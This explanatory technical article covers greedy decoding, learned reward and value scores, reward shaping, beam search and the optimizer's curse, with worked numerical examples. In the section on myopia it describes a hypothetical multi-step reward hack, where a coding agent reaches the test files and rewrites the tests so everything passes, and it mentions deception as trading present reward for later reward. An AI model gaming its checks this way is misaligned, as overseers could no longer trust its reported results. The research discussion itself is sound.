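# Greedy optimization of a learned reward, and short-sightedness as a hazard or a safeguard

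## Greedy choice, learned scores and short-sightedness

A greedy procedure builds a solution one step at a time, taking the option that scores highest at each step and never revising earlier choices. Such procedures take little compute and find the best solution to some problems, but for many others they find a worse one. In current AI systems, the score often comes from a trained model instead of a hand-written formula. A language model chooses the next token (a word or part of a word), a system for solving mathematical problems chooses the next line of a calculation, and a software agent chooses the next command to run. Choosing this way can miss better solutions, because a step that looks poor now may lead to something much better later. Some AI safety researchers nevertheless regard short-sightedness as a possible safeguard, because a harmful plan may also bring a reward only after several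 steps.

### States, actions and returns

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A state is the situation in which a choice arises, such as a chess position or the text a language model has produced so far. An action is one of the options available in that state. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its policy is the rule it follows, which gives a probability to each action available in each state. A trajectory is a complete sequence of steps, and a prefix is its opening part. An episode is one such run, after which the agent starts afresh.

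Each action brings a reward, which is a single number. The return is the total reward along the trajectory. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

All rewards count equally when γ = 1, but only r₁ remains when γ = 0, so an agent that maximizes the return in that case maximizes only its next reward.

Suppose an agent has two steps to take. Option A scores 5 on the first step and option B scores 3. The best second step then adds 0 after A and 9 after B. A greedy agent compares only the first-step scores, so it takes A and ends with 5, while the best plan starts with B and ends with 12. The greedy agent does worse even though both first-step scores are accurate. The agent doesn't have to be unusually patient for B to be better. With a discount factor γ, B is worth 3 + 9γ, which exceeds 5 whenever γ is above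 2/9.

How good B is depends on how the second choice is made. Suppose B leads to two further actions, one worth 9 and the other worth nothing. The optimal value of a state is the best return still reachable from it, so the optimal value after B is 9. The policy value of a state is the average return from it when a particular policy makes the later choices. A policy that picks between the two actions by coin toss earns 4.5 on average, so B is worth 7.5 in total, still more than A. A policy that picks the good action only one time in ten earns 0.9 on average. B is then worth 3.9 in total, and an agent with no better policy is better off taking A.

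### Where the scores come from

The rules of chess determine who has won, but no rule determines whether a summary is accurate and well written, so a trained model has to score it. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for producing text with a trained language model, describes how a reward function approximates the user's notion of which outputs are acceptable, and a scoring function, often a trained one, approximates the reward function. Either approximation can introduce errors.

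Some learned scores apply to finished outputs and others to prefixes. Prefix scores are harder to interpret because a number attached to a partial solution can mean several things. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe the main possibilities. One is the probability that the language model itself gives to the text so far, which measures how expected the text is but does not directly measure its usefulness. Another is an estimate of the chance that the prefix will end in a correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from ratings of individual steps, and a system can either add up its scores along the prefix or use its score for the partial solution as a whole. A system can also complete the prefix several times and average the results, without using a trained scorer.

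The chance of ending in a correct answer is a policy value, since it depends on which model completes the reasoning. A strong model may be likely to finish a half-written proof correctly when a weak one has almost no chance. Hariri and colleagues identify this probability as the ideal score for a search that commits to one prefix and returns a single completion drawn from it. An accurate rating of the latest step is a different quantity, though both can be called a score or a reward. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the immediate reward of a step from the value of a partial line of reasoning. Option B has an immediate reward of 3, but its value over the whole plan is 12.

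Wei and colleagues also warn that "reward" means different things in search and in training. During search, a reward guides the work on a single problem without changing the model, so a flawed score can spoil that one answer. During training, the reward changes the model's parameters, so a flawed score can cause lasting faults in its behavior on later problems.

Learned step scores were first used for solutions to math problems and similar reasoning tasks, but are now used more widely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, includes ToolPRM, which scores each decision in a call to an external software function, and AgentPRM, which scores an agent's intermediate actions.

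### Four procedures for choosing

Greedy choice is the simplest way to use any of these scores. In text generation, it means repeatedly appending the most probable next token. Welleck and colleagues point out that the result may not be the most probable sequence, because that sequence may begin with a less probable token. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the corresponding policy for agents, which takes the action with the highest immediate evaluation in each state, although success is measured by the sum of evaluations over the whole trajectory. Option A is a small example of what the paper calls a "myopic trap", an action that has the best local score but leads to a poor outcome.

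Beam search carries several prefixes forward at once. At each step it extends all of them, scores the extensions, keeps the best K and discards the rest. With K = 1 it is greedy choice. With K = 2 it keeps both A and B in the example and finds the plan worth 12. But if there is a third opening option that scores 4 and leads to nothing, a beam of two keeps that option and A, and drops B. Once the search has discarded every prefix of a correct solution, further computation cannot recover that solution. Hariri and colleagues explain that discarding is safe only if the test never rejects a prefix that could still lead to a correct solution, and learned scores generally don't guarantee this.

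Best-of-N compares outputs only after they are complete. A model generates N outputs, a scorer rates each one, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. Because the scorer rates finished plans, it can easily rank a plan worth 12 above one worth 5, but the good plan must be among the samples. If the model produces it one time in ten, the probability that it appears is about 65 percent with ten independent samples and about 88 percent with twenty.

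Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead learns from simulated continuations where to look next. It builds a tree of possible choices by repeating a cycle of four operations:

1. Starting from the present state, it follows promising actions down the tree.
2. On reaching the edge of the explored part, it adds a new action.
3. It simulates a continuation from there, or asks a trained model for an estimate.
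4. It passes the result back to every choice on the path.

As *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) puts it, this "gradually improves the estimated value of each action". A common rule for following actions down the tree picks the one with the largest sum of two terms, the average result so far and a bonus for neglect:

average + c√(ln n / nₐ)

In this formula, n is the number of visits to the state, nₐ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. In the example, random continuations give an average total of 7.5 after B and 5 after A. The search therefore tends to favor B, and as it concentrates on the second action worth 9, the average for B rises towards 12. This kind of search can require a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, used 1,600 simulations for each move, and Welleck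 and colleagues note that so many can be prohibitive when every simulation calls a large language model.

### Why the top-scored step can be wrong

In the A/B example, greedy choice fails because the score leaves out later consequences. The scores of 5 and 3 are correct for what they measure, but neither includes the later 9.

A score can also be noisy. For example, a scorer that estimates the value of the whole plan should give A a 5 and B a 12, but its scores may have random errors of several points in either direction. If it gives A a 10 and B an 8, the agent takes A. More data or repeated scoring may reduce these errors because they aren't consistently too high or too low.

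The score may also measure the wrong thing. A model trained on human ratings may have learned how convincing a solution looks. Even if its scores are precise and account for everything that follows, it can still score a persuasive wrong proof higher than a clumsy correct one. Averaging many of its ratings would not fix this, because the average would only measure persuasiveness more precisely.

Lookahead, which judges a step by simulating what could follow it, is the natural remedy for missing consequences. Simulating one more step reveals the 9 behind option B. But lookahead also compares many more possibilities than greedy choice does, and if a noisy score decides between them, some candidate is more likely to win because of an error in its score. Hariri and colleagues make the same point about best-of-N, where exposure to errors in the score grows with the number of candidates. Over-optimization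 means pushing a learned score so high that the true quality behind it stops rising or starts to fall.

Foresight can do even more damage when the score measures the wrong thing. Suppose the agent also has an option C, whose first step scores 2 and is really worth 2, but whose second step scores 20 and is really worth nothing. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might first do some tidying that happens to give it access to the test files, then rewrite the tests so that everything passes. A greedy agent rejects C because its first step scores 2, less than the 5 it can get elsewhere. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of 5, 12 and 22, chooses C, and ends with a true return of 2, which is less than the greedy agent gets.

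The damage depends on how the result of the simulation is evaluated. Wei and colleagues find tree search most effective where the final result can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and program synthesis. They report that MCTS-based methods in such domains typically show gains of roughly 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding. Averaging over many simulations can also cancel some of the noise. Neither advantage helps much when the only way to evaluate the result is a learned score with a systematic error.

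### Three things called myopic

Writers on AI use "myopic", or short-sighted, to describe a decision procedure, a training objective or an agent's own reasoning. One of these can be myopic when the others are not, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

A decision procedure is myopic if it ranks options by their present scores without comparing plans. Its results need not be short-sighted, because the scores may already account for future consequences. If such scores are 5 for A and 12 for B, greedy choice picks B.

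A training objective is myopic if each action is reinforced only by its immediate reward, as with γ = 0. Here too, the foresight may come from the reward itself. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which combines short-sighted optimization with far-sighted reward. An overseer who can see that B leads to 9 more may approve of B more strongly than of A, and an agent that learns only from immediate approval will then learn to choose B.

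An agent's own reasoning is myopic if its decisions ignore consequences beyond the current step or episode. The training method does not determine whether this is so. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training might produce "myopic cognition" but is not sufficient for it, and notes that no one has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. The post defines one variety, "time-limited" myopia, by a time discount rate of zero. This means γ = 0 in the notation above, whereas in economics a discount rate of zero means that the future counts in full. Training that is not myopic can also produce myopic reasoning. For example, a game-playing network may learn from the results of whole games and then choose each move without any search.

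Option C is what Farquhar and colleagues call a multi-step reward hack, a plan whose early steps set up a later reward that the designers did not intend to give. They report that ordinary reinforcement learning produces such hacks and that their method can prevent them, even when the overseer cannot detect them. Deception may work similarly, since *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests viewing it as giving up reward now for reward later. But B also gives up immediate reward. An agent that compares only immediate scores rejects both B and C because each begins with a score below 5, and those scores do not distinguish the good plan from the harmful one. The question is when an AI system can benefit from plans like B without becoming able to find plans like C, and, when that is not possible, whether it is worse to lose the benefits of B or to risk the harms of C.

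## When the best-scored step belongs to the best plan

In the A/B example, greedy choice finds the better plan once the scores include what follows each option. More generally, Bellman's equation, the basic equation of sequential decision theory, shows that a greedy agent is optimal whenever each option's score includes the best return that can follow it.

### Scores that already contain the future

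The equation relates the optimal value V* of a state s to the optimal value of the next state s′:

V*(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γV*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the state it leads to. If the next state is random, the average of V* over the possible next states replaces V*(s′). The quantity in brackets is the optimal value of the action, Q*(s, a). With γ = 1, it is 5 + 0 = 5 for A and 3 + 9 = 12 for B.

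If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q*, the equation guarantees that at each step the reward it receives plus the discounted optimal value of the state it reaches equals the optimal value of the state it left. In the example, the agent starts with 12 available, collects 3 by taking B, and has 9 left to collect on the second step. Its rewards add up to the optimal value of the starting state, which is the best return any plan can achieve.

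Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that beam search finds a best output at any width, including a width of one, when its score is the optimal value. Extra width doesn't help because the computation that produced the scores already accounted for later steps. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, describe value functions as "look-ahead functions" that predict the final reward from an intermediate state.

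A greedy procedure can therefore account for later steps to the extent that its scores do, which can help or hurt. Option C, whose second step scores 20 but is really worth nothing, has an optimal value of 22 under the flawed reward. An agent that chooses greedily by that value takes C, even though it never simulates a second step.

### Moving later rewards forward

The same idea can be built into the reward. Designers often add rewards for apparent progress, because an agent learns slowly if it gets no reward until the end of a task. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which behavior is best. Klassen's 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each stretch it rides and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each stretch in the right direction, riding one stretch forward earns a net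 2 points and riding back loses 1, so the round trip earns 1 point. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent with a similar reward rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the subject of Klassen's lecture, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

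γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If each stretch towards the goal raises the potential by 3, the bicycle gains 3 points for riding it forward and loses 3 for riding it back. A round trip then loses 2 points overall, as it did before the shaping.

Adding up the extra rewards along a whole trajectory shows why this works. The potential of each intermediate state enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Discounting gives both terms the same weight, so they cancel. For a trajectory of H steps from s₀ to s_H, what remains is

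shaped return = original return + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

All plans from the same starting state share the term Φ(s₀). If the term for the final state is zero, shaping changes every plan's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues prove that the potential form is also necessary, because any other change except rescaling the rewards can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

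The final term vanishes in endless tasks with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, but real training runs end. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) warns that the last state depends on the policy, so maximizing the shaped return may no longer maximize the original one. For example, a potential of 8 at the end of plan A and zero everywhere else raises A's return from 5 to 13, above B's 12. Setting the potential to zero at the last step fixes this, a remedy that *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits to Grzes.

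One choice of potential removes the need to plan at all. Let Φ equal the optimal value, which in the A/B example is 12 at the start, 0 after A, 9 after B and 0 at the end. With γ = 1, the rewards become:

| Plan | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A, then nothing more to gain | 5 + 0 = 5 | −7 + 0 = −7 |
| B, then the good second action | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B, then the worthless second action | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 − 9 = −9 |

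Each total is 12 lower than before, so the ranking is the same. But an agent that looks only at its next reward now chooses B over A, because 0 is more than −7, and then takes the good second action. In general, the shaped reward is r(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s). By Bellman's equation, this is zero for a best action and negative for any other, by the amount of return that action loses. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, describe this as a planning horizon of one step. Even myopic training on this reward, with a discount factor of zero, can therefore teach far-sighted behavior.

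But someone has to know V*, the optimal value function, and *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that access to it makes the original problem trivial. In practice, designers use a guess. Ng and colleagues tested one in a grid world where the agent loses 1 point per step. An attempted move succeeds 80 percent of the time and is otherwise replaced by a random move. Their potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a state eight squares away gets −10. Such potentials substantially reduced learning time. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for some learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as using it as the learner's initial value estimates.

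### What an error in the score can cost

A trained model only approximates V*, and small errors can matter a great deal over a long task. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, calculate how much. Suppose an estimate is within ε of the optimal value in every state, and an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted estimated value. Then its expected return falls short of the optimum by at most

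2γε / (1 − γ)

The proof starts from the state where the agent's loss, L, is largest. If the agent takes action b there when action a is better, b must have scored at least as high as a under the estimates. The estimates can overrate what follows b by at most ε and underrate what follows a by at most ε. These errors are discounted by γ because they concern values one step later, so b is worse than a by at most 2γε. From the next state on, the agent can lose at most L more, also discounted by γ. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

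If γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 19.8. An error of one thousandth of the largest return can therefore lower the agent's return by almost a fifth of that maximum, because the agent may make a small mistake at every step.

Sun and colleagues construct a task in which the loss really is of the order of γε/(1 − γ), so the bound is not only an artifact of a cautious proof. The estimates in their example are close to the true values but rank the actions in the wrong order. They also show that planning k steps before relying on the estimate reduces the multiplier of ε, apart from constant factors, from γ/(1 − γ) to γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). For γ = 0.99 and ten steps, the multiplier falls from 99 to about 9.5.

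Many errors do much less harm than the bound allows. Adding 50 to the estimated value of every state makes ε equal to 50, but changes no decision, since every action gains the same amount. Errors do harm when they reverse the order of two actions, and they do the most harm when the reversals recur along the trajectory. The bound is also hard to apply to a trained scorer, because measuring ε directly requires knowing the optimal value that the scorer is supposed to replace.

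An agent may fail completely at its task and still lose little return. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only purpose is to reach a goal. If the goal is worth 1, lies 50 steps away and γ is 0.9, its discounted value at the start is about 0.005. An agent that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

### An exact score for the wrong continuation

A score can also have no errors at all and still mislead, if it is a policy value instead of the optimal value. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example for sequences of any even length. In the version with six steps, a model chooses 0 or 1 at each step, and the base policy, meaning the model without any guidance, chooses by coin toss. The rewards for the 64 possible outputs are:

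- 1 if the first step is 0 and the last three steps are all 0, which is true of 4 outputs
- 1/4 if the first step is 1, which is true of 32 outputs
- 0 for the remaining 28 outputs

The score of a prefix is its exact average reward when coin tosses choose the remaining steps. After a first step of 0, the last three steps are all 0 with probability 1/8, so the score is 1/8. After a first step of 1, the reward is always 1/4, so the score is 1/4. Greedy choice therefore starts with 1 and earns 1/4, although choosing 0 at all four steps would have earned 1.

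Beam search with a width of four does no better. It keeps both prefixes after the first step and all four after the second. After the third step it has eight candidates for four places. The four that begin with 1 score 1/4, and the four that begin with 0 score 1/8 because none of the three decisive steps has come yet, so the search discards every prefix that could lead to a reward of 1. A width of five would keep one of them after the third step, but after the fourth it would at best tie with eight others for the five places.

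Suppose a procedure instead samples each step with probability proportional to its base probability times the same score. The first step is then 0 with probability (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3. If the first step is 0, the procedure never makes a wrong choice in the last three steps, because a 1 there has a score of zero. It therefore earns 1 a third of the time and 1/4 otherwise, an average of 1/2. The procedure is equivalent to sampling complete outputs in proportion to their base probability times their reward.

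The gap grows quickly with length. At 20 steps, beam search with any width up to 512 earns 1/512, while sampling in proportion to reward still earns more than 1/3 on average. Rohatgi and colleagues caution that beam search does better than sampling on some other problems. They use this example to motivate a sampler that can also backtrack by erasing steps it has already chosen.

The score of 1/8 is correct if coin tosses make all the later choices. But the search makes those choices itself, and the score doesn't account for how much better they would be. A greedy agent still improves on the base policy, which averages only 3/16 here, because each of its choices is at least as good as the base policy's average choice. If the score were the optimal value instead, a first step of 0 would score 1, and greedy choice would find a best output.

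Scores learned from rollouts are of this averaged kind. A rollout is a complete output that the base model generates, and the usual training procedure is as follows:

1. Generate many rollouts and record the reward of each.
2. Pair every prefix of a rollout with that final reward.
3. Train a model to predict the reward from the prefix, with the smallest possible squared error.

The mean return is the prediction with the smallest squared error. If 800 rollouts begin with 0, and 100 of them earn 1 and the rest earn nothing, the best prediction for that prefix is 0.125, even though a reward of 1 is available. Training on the best return instead would require finding the best completion of each prefix, which is the search problem that the score was meant to make easier.

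The six-step example, however, depends on partial credit. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing greedily by the exact values of a uniformly random policy is optimal if every final answer is either right or wrong and each choice leads to its own branch. A prefix's value is the average of its extensions' values, so the highest-scored extension scores at least as high as the prefix. If the score starts above zero, greedy choice keeps it above zero to the end, where only a correct answer has a positive score. The argument works for any fixed base policy with some chance of success. It fails at the last stage of the six-step example because a positive score there may be 1/4 instead of 1.

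A math problem with a checkable answer meets these conditions, unlike a summary graded from 1 to 10. But the theorem needs exact values. When random choices almost never lead to a correct answer, the values are so close to zero that small errors in a trained model can reverse their order. The practical algorithm from He and colleagues samples steps using approximate values instead of always taking the highest-valued step, because greedy choice keeps returning the same solution. On competition mathematics, its single-attempt success rate was 8.2 percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

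Choosing greedily by policy values often works outside mathematics too. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed exact values for 155 deterministic environments made from Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds. Choosing greedily by the random policy's values was optimal in 104 of them, about two-thirds. It was optimal in 80 of the 95 environments that PPO, a standard learning algorithm, solved within five million steps, and in 24 of the other 60. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), tested randomized versions, and the same method came within 5 percent of the best return in more than half. Failures like the six-step example are therefore far from universal, though these environments are benchmarks for learning algorithms, and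 those in the original set have horizons of at most 200 steps.

### Problems where immediate gains are enough

For some problems, greedy choice needs no value function because their structure ensures that a good immediate choice does little or no damage later. The classic case is a matroid, a rule about which sets of items are allowed. *String Submodular Functions with Curvature Constraints* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2013) gives its two defining properties. Any subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and if one allowed set is larger than another, some item found only in the larger set can be added to the smaller one to make another allowed set. If each item has a fixed nonnegative value and a set's value is the sum of its items' values, then repeatedly adding the most valuable item that keeps the set allowed produces a best set.

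Connecting towns by cable is an example. A set of cables is allowed if it contains no loop, and repeatedly adding the cheapest allowed cable produces the cheapest network that connects every town. An early choice can't block a better network, because the second property always allows one cable to be exchanged for another.

Often the value of an item depends on what the set already contains. A second sensor adds little if it covers the same area as the first. A function g that gives a value to each set is submodular if such gains never grow as the set does:

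g(S ∪ {j}) − g(S) ≥ g(T ∪ {j}) − g(T) whenever T contains S but not j

A set function is monotone if adding items never lowers its value. For a monotone submodular function that gives the empty set a value of zero, Nemhauser and colleagues proved that greedily choosing k items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. Fisher and colleagues proved that greedy selection achieves at least half of the best possible value when the allowed sets form a general matroid.

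The 63 percent holds because each greedy choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the current set's value and the best set's. Adding all k items of the best set would close the gap. Their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would close 1/k of the gap or more by itself, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best value, which is less than 1/e, or about 37 percent.

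Suppose a designer can place two sensors to cover six locations. One sensor would cover locations 1 to 3, another 4 to 6, and a third 2 to 5. Greedy choice starts with the third because it covers four locations, and then either of the others adds only one more, for a total of five. The first two sensors together would cover all six. Greedy choice therefore reaches 83 percent of the best value, above the 75 percent that the formula guarantees for k = 2.

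Similar guarantees exist for agents that act in sequence. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the idea to policies that observe the result of each choice before making the next. Zhang and colleagues report that Streeter and Golovin proved the 63 percent guarantee for plans in which order matters, if adding actions to the beginning or end of a plan never lowers its value and the gain from an action never grows as the plan before it gets longer.

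A trap violates the condition about the beginning. Suppose an agent has ten steps. An ordinary action earns 4 each time, and one special action earns 5 but makes every later action worthless. Gains never grow in this task, and no action lowers what the agent has already earned, but starting with the special action reduces the value of everything after it. A greedy agent takes the special action immediately and ends with 5. The best plan is to take it last, which earns 9 × 4 + 5 = 41.

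Late payoffs violate the condition that gains never grow. The second action in plan B is worth 9 after B but nothing without it. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, a plan can't be worth more than the sum of what its actions would earn separately as first steps. For plan B that sum is 3 + 0 = 3, while the plan is worth 12. Without the condition, a greedy planner isn't guaranteed any fixed fraction of the best total. If the late reward were 900 instead of 9, the planner would still choose A and earn 5 out of a possible 903. Many long tasks have this form, such as writing a program that earns nothing until its last part is in place.

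## Why the highest-scored candidate tends to be overrated

When a procedure picks the candidate with the highest of several noisy scores, that candidate usually ranks first partly because of its quality and partly because of a lucky error. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if the errors average to zero for every candidate.

### How choosing inflates a score

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) gave the effect its name in the study of business decisions. Its first example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options, each worth 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option that looks best is worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate.

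An overrated choice can still be the best one. If each option is better than the next by 1, the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 on average, but it is the best one 73 percent of the time. With gaps of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original paper, where a simulation error had made the overrating look much smaller.

Their remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a variance of 1. A score of 4 whose error has a variance of 3 then shrinks to 4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1, while a score of 3 whose error has a variance of 1 shrinks only to 1.5. The second option is therefore better despite its lower score. If all scores are equally reliable and every option had the same expected value beforehand, the adjustment removes the disappointment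 without changing the choice.

The inflation grows with the number of candidates. For n equally good candidates with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds the true value on average by at most

σ√(2 ln n)

To see why, let M be the largest error and t any positive number. Then e^(tM) is no larger than the sum of e^(t × error) over all n candidates, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tM) is at most n·e^(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, e raised to the average of tM is no larger than the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of M is at most (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals the formula above.

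The exact averages are lower than the formula's values: 1.54σ rather than 2.15σ for 10 candidates, 2.51σ rather than 3.03σ for 100, and 3.24σ rather than 3.72σ for 1,000. The hundredfold increase from 10 to 1,000 candidates only about doubles the inflation.

*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) traced many failures to this overestimation. It studied Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. If the next state has n equally good actions, and the errors in their estimated values are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, one update overestimates by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions and γ close to 1, that is about two-thirds of ε.

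Each update also copies the inflated maximum into an earlier state's estimate, where it can enter another maximum. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that with five actions and a goal worth 1 that is 60 steps away, learning is likely to fail once ε exceeds about 0.009. In their simulated robot task, their best method failed completely when γ was 0.98 or more. Some neural networks learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no final reward exceeded 1. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed using one set of estimates to choose the action and a second set to estimate its value. A chance error that gets an action chosen then doesn't inflate its estimated value, though this method sometimes underestimates instead.

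### A limit on the useful number of candidates

Beam search also selects the highest of many noisy scores. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how many candidates beam search should compare. The derivation assumes that exactly one of n candidates is correct, that this candidate is better than the others by Δ, and that every score has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ.

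The correct candidate's score is a single draw, so its average is not inflated. The best wrong score is the maximum of n − 1 draws, which the formula above inflates by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). On average the two are level when

Δ = σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

This limit is about 2.6 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, 8.4 when it is 2 and 91 when it is 3, so halving the noise can allow a far larger search. In the experiments, a beam of width k extends each of its k prefixes in k ways. That makes k² candidates, so these limits allow widths of at most 1, 2 and 9.

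Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on the 5,975 questions of MR-BEN, a reasoning benchmark with ten subjects from mathematics to medicine. One was perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the language model, with lower perplexity earning a higher score. The other was Math-Shepherd, a PRM. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each produced one reasoning step at a time. The accuracies, in percent, were:

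| Scorer | Model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity | Llama | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity | Mistral | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| PRM | Qwen | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| PRM | Llama | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| PRM | Mistral | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

At width 4 (16 candidates per step), perplexity scoring changed accuracy by about 0, −5.4 and −3.9 points, while PRM scoring raised it by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. The same search improved accuracy when it used the better scorer, which agrees with the theory's main prediction.

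However, the experiment doesn't test the formula itself, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred each scorer's limit from the same accuracies the limit was meant to explain. They also never reached a width beyond which accuracy with PRM scoring kept falling. They stopped at width 4 because one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a GPU.

### Overrated but still the best choice

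The formula gives the point where the best wrong score equals the correct one on average, but search can still be very useful beyond it. With Δ/σ = 2 and eight candidates, just below the limit, the correct candidate scores highest 71 percent of the time, while a random pick would be correct 12.5 percent of the time. With 100 candidates, far above the limit, the correct candidate still scores highest 32 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a random pick. The limit is also too low for small pools, because √(2 ln n) overstates the inflation there. The exact average of the best wrong score reaches 2σ at about 27 wrong candidates, rather than the seven that the formula gives.

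Success falls from 71 to 32 percent in this example because the pool contains only one correct candidate, however large it gets. Dalal and colleagues present this as a worst case and say that search may keep helping beyond their limit. When a language model samples candidates independently, the share of correct ones stays roughly constant as the pool grows, so correct candidates also get more chances at a scoring error in their favor.

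Suppose that 10 percent of candidates are correct, that correct ones score 1 on average and wrong ones 0, and that the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1. About 6 percent of candidates that score 0 are correct, compared with 33 percent of those that score 2 and 79 percent of those that score 4. A larger pool tends to produce a higher winning score, so its winner tends to be more overrated but also more likely to be correct.

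*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this more generally. If the error is Gaussian and independent of quality, the average quality of candidates with a given score never falls as the score rises. A bigger pool therefore can't lower the winner's average quality. A pool of one is just a random candidate, so the winner is on average at least as good as a random candidate. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) finds that under these conditions accuracy approaches 100 percent as the pool grows, as long as correct answers have the higher average score.

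Independent Gaussian noise is therefore a poor explanation for the losses with perplexity scoring. Dalal and colleagues examined 2,770 selections in high-school biology, and in 44 percent of them the top two scores differed by less than 0.1. In one problem, a wrong line of reasoning beat the correct one by 0.009. Choices that close are nearly random, but choosing randomly among sampled steps would leave accuracy roughly unchanged. Either perplexity scoring favored the wrong steps, for example because they were more predictable, or the losses were partly due to chance. The standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, although these also include differences between subjects.

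### When a larger pool really does lower quality

Quality can fall if the share of good candidates shrinks as the pool grows. This can happen when a search adds less and less promising candidates to the pool, as a wide beam may do in machine translation.

Heavy-tailed errors can cause a fall even when the share stays constant. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible. For example, a scorer might be nearly perfect except that one time in a thousand a glitch adds a random amount of up to 10,000 points. A pool of 10 candidates contains a glitch about 1 percent of the time, and a pool of 5,000 about 99 percent. When there is a glitch, the candidate with the largest one wins, regardless of its quality.

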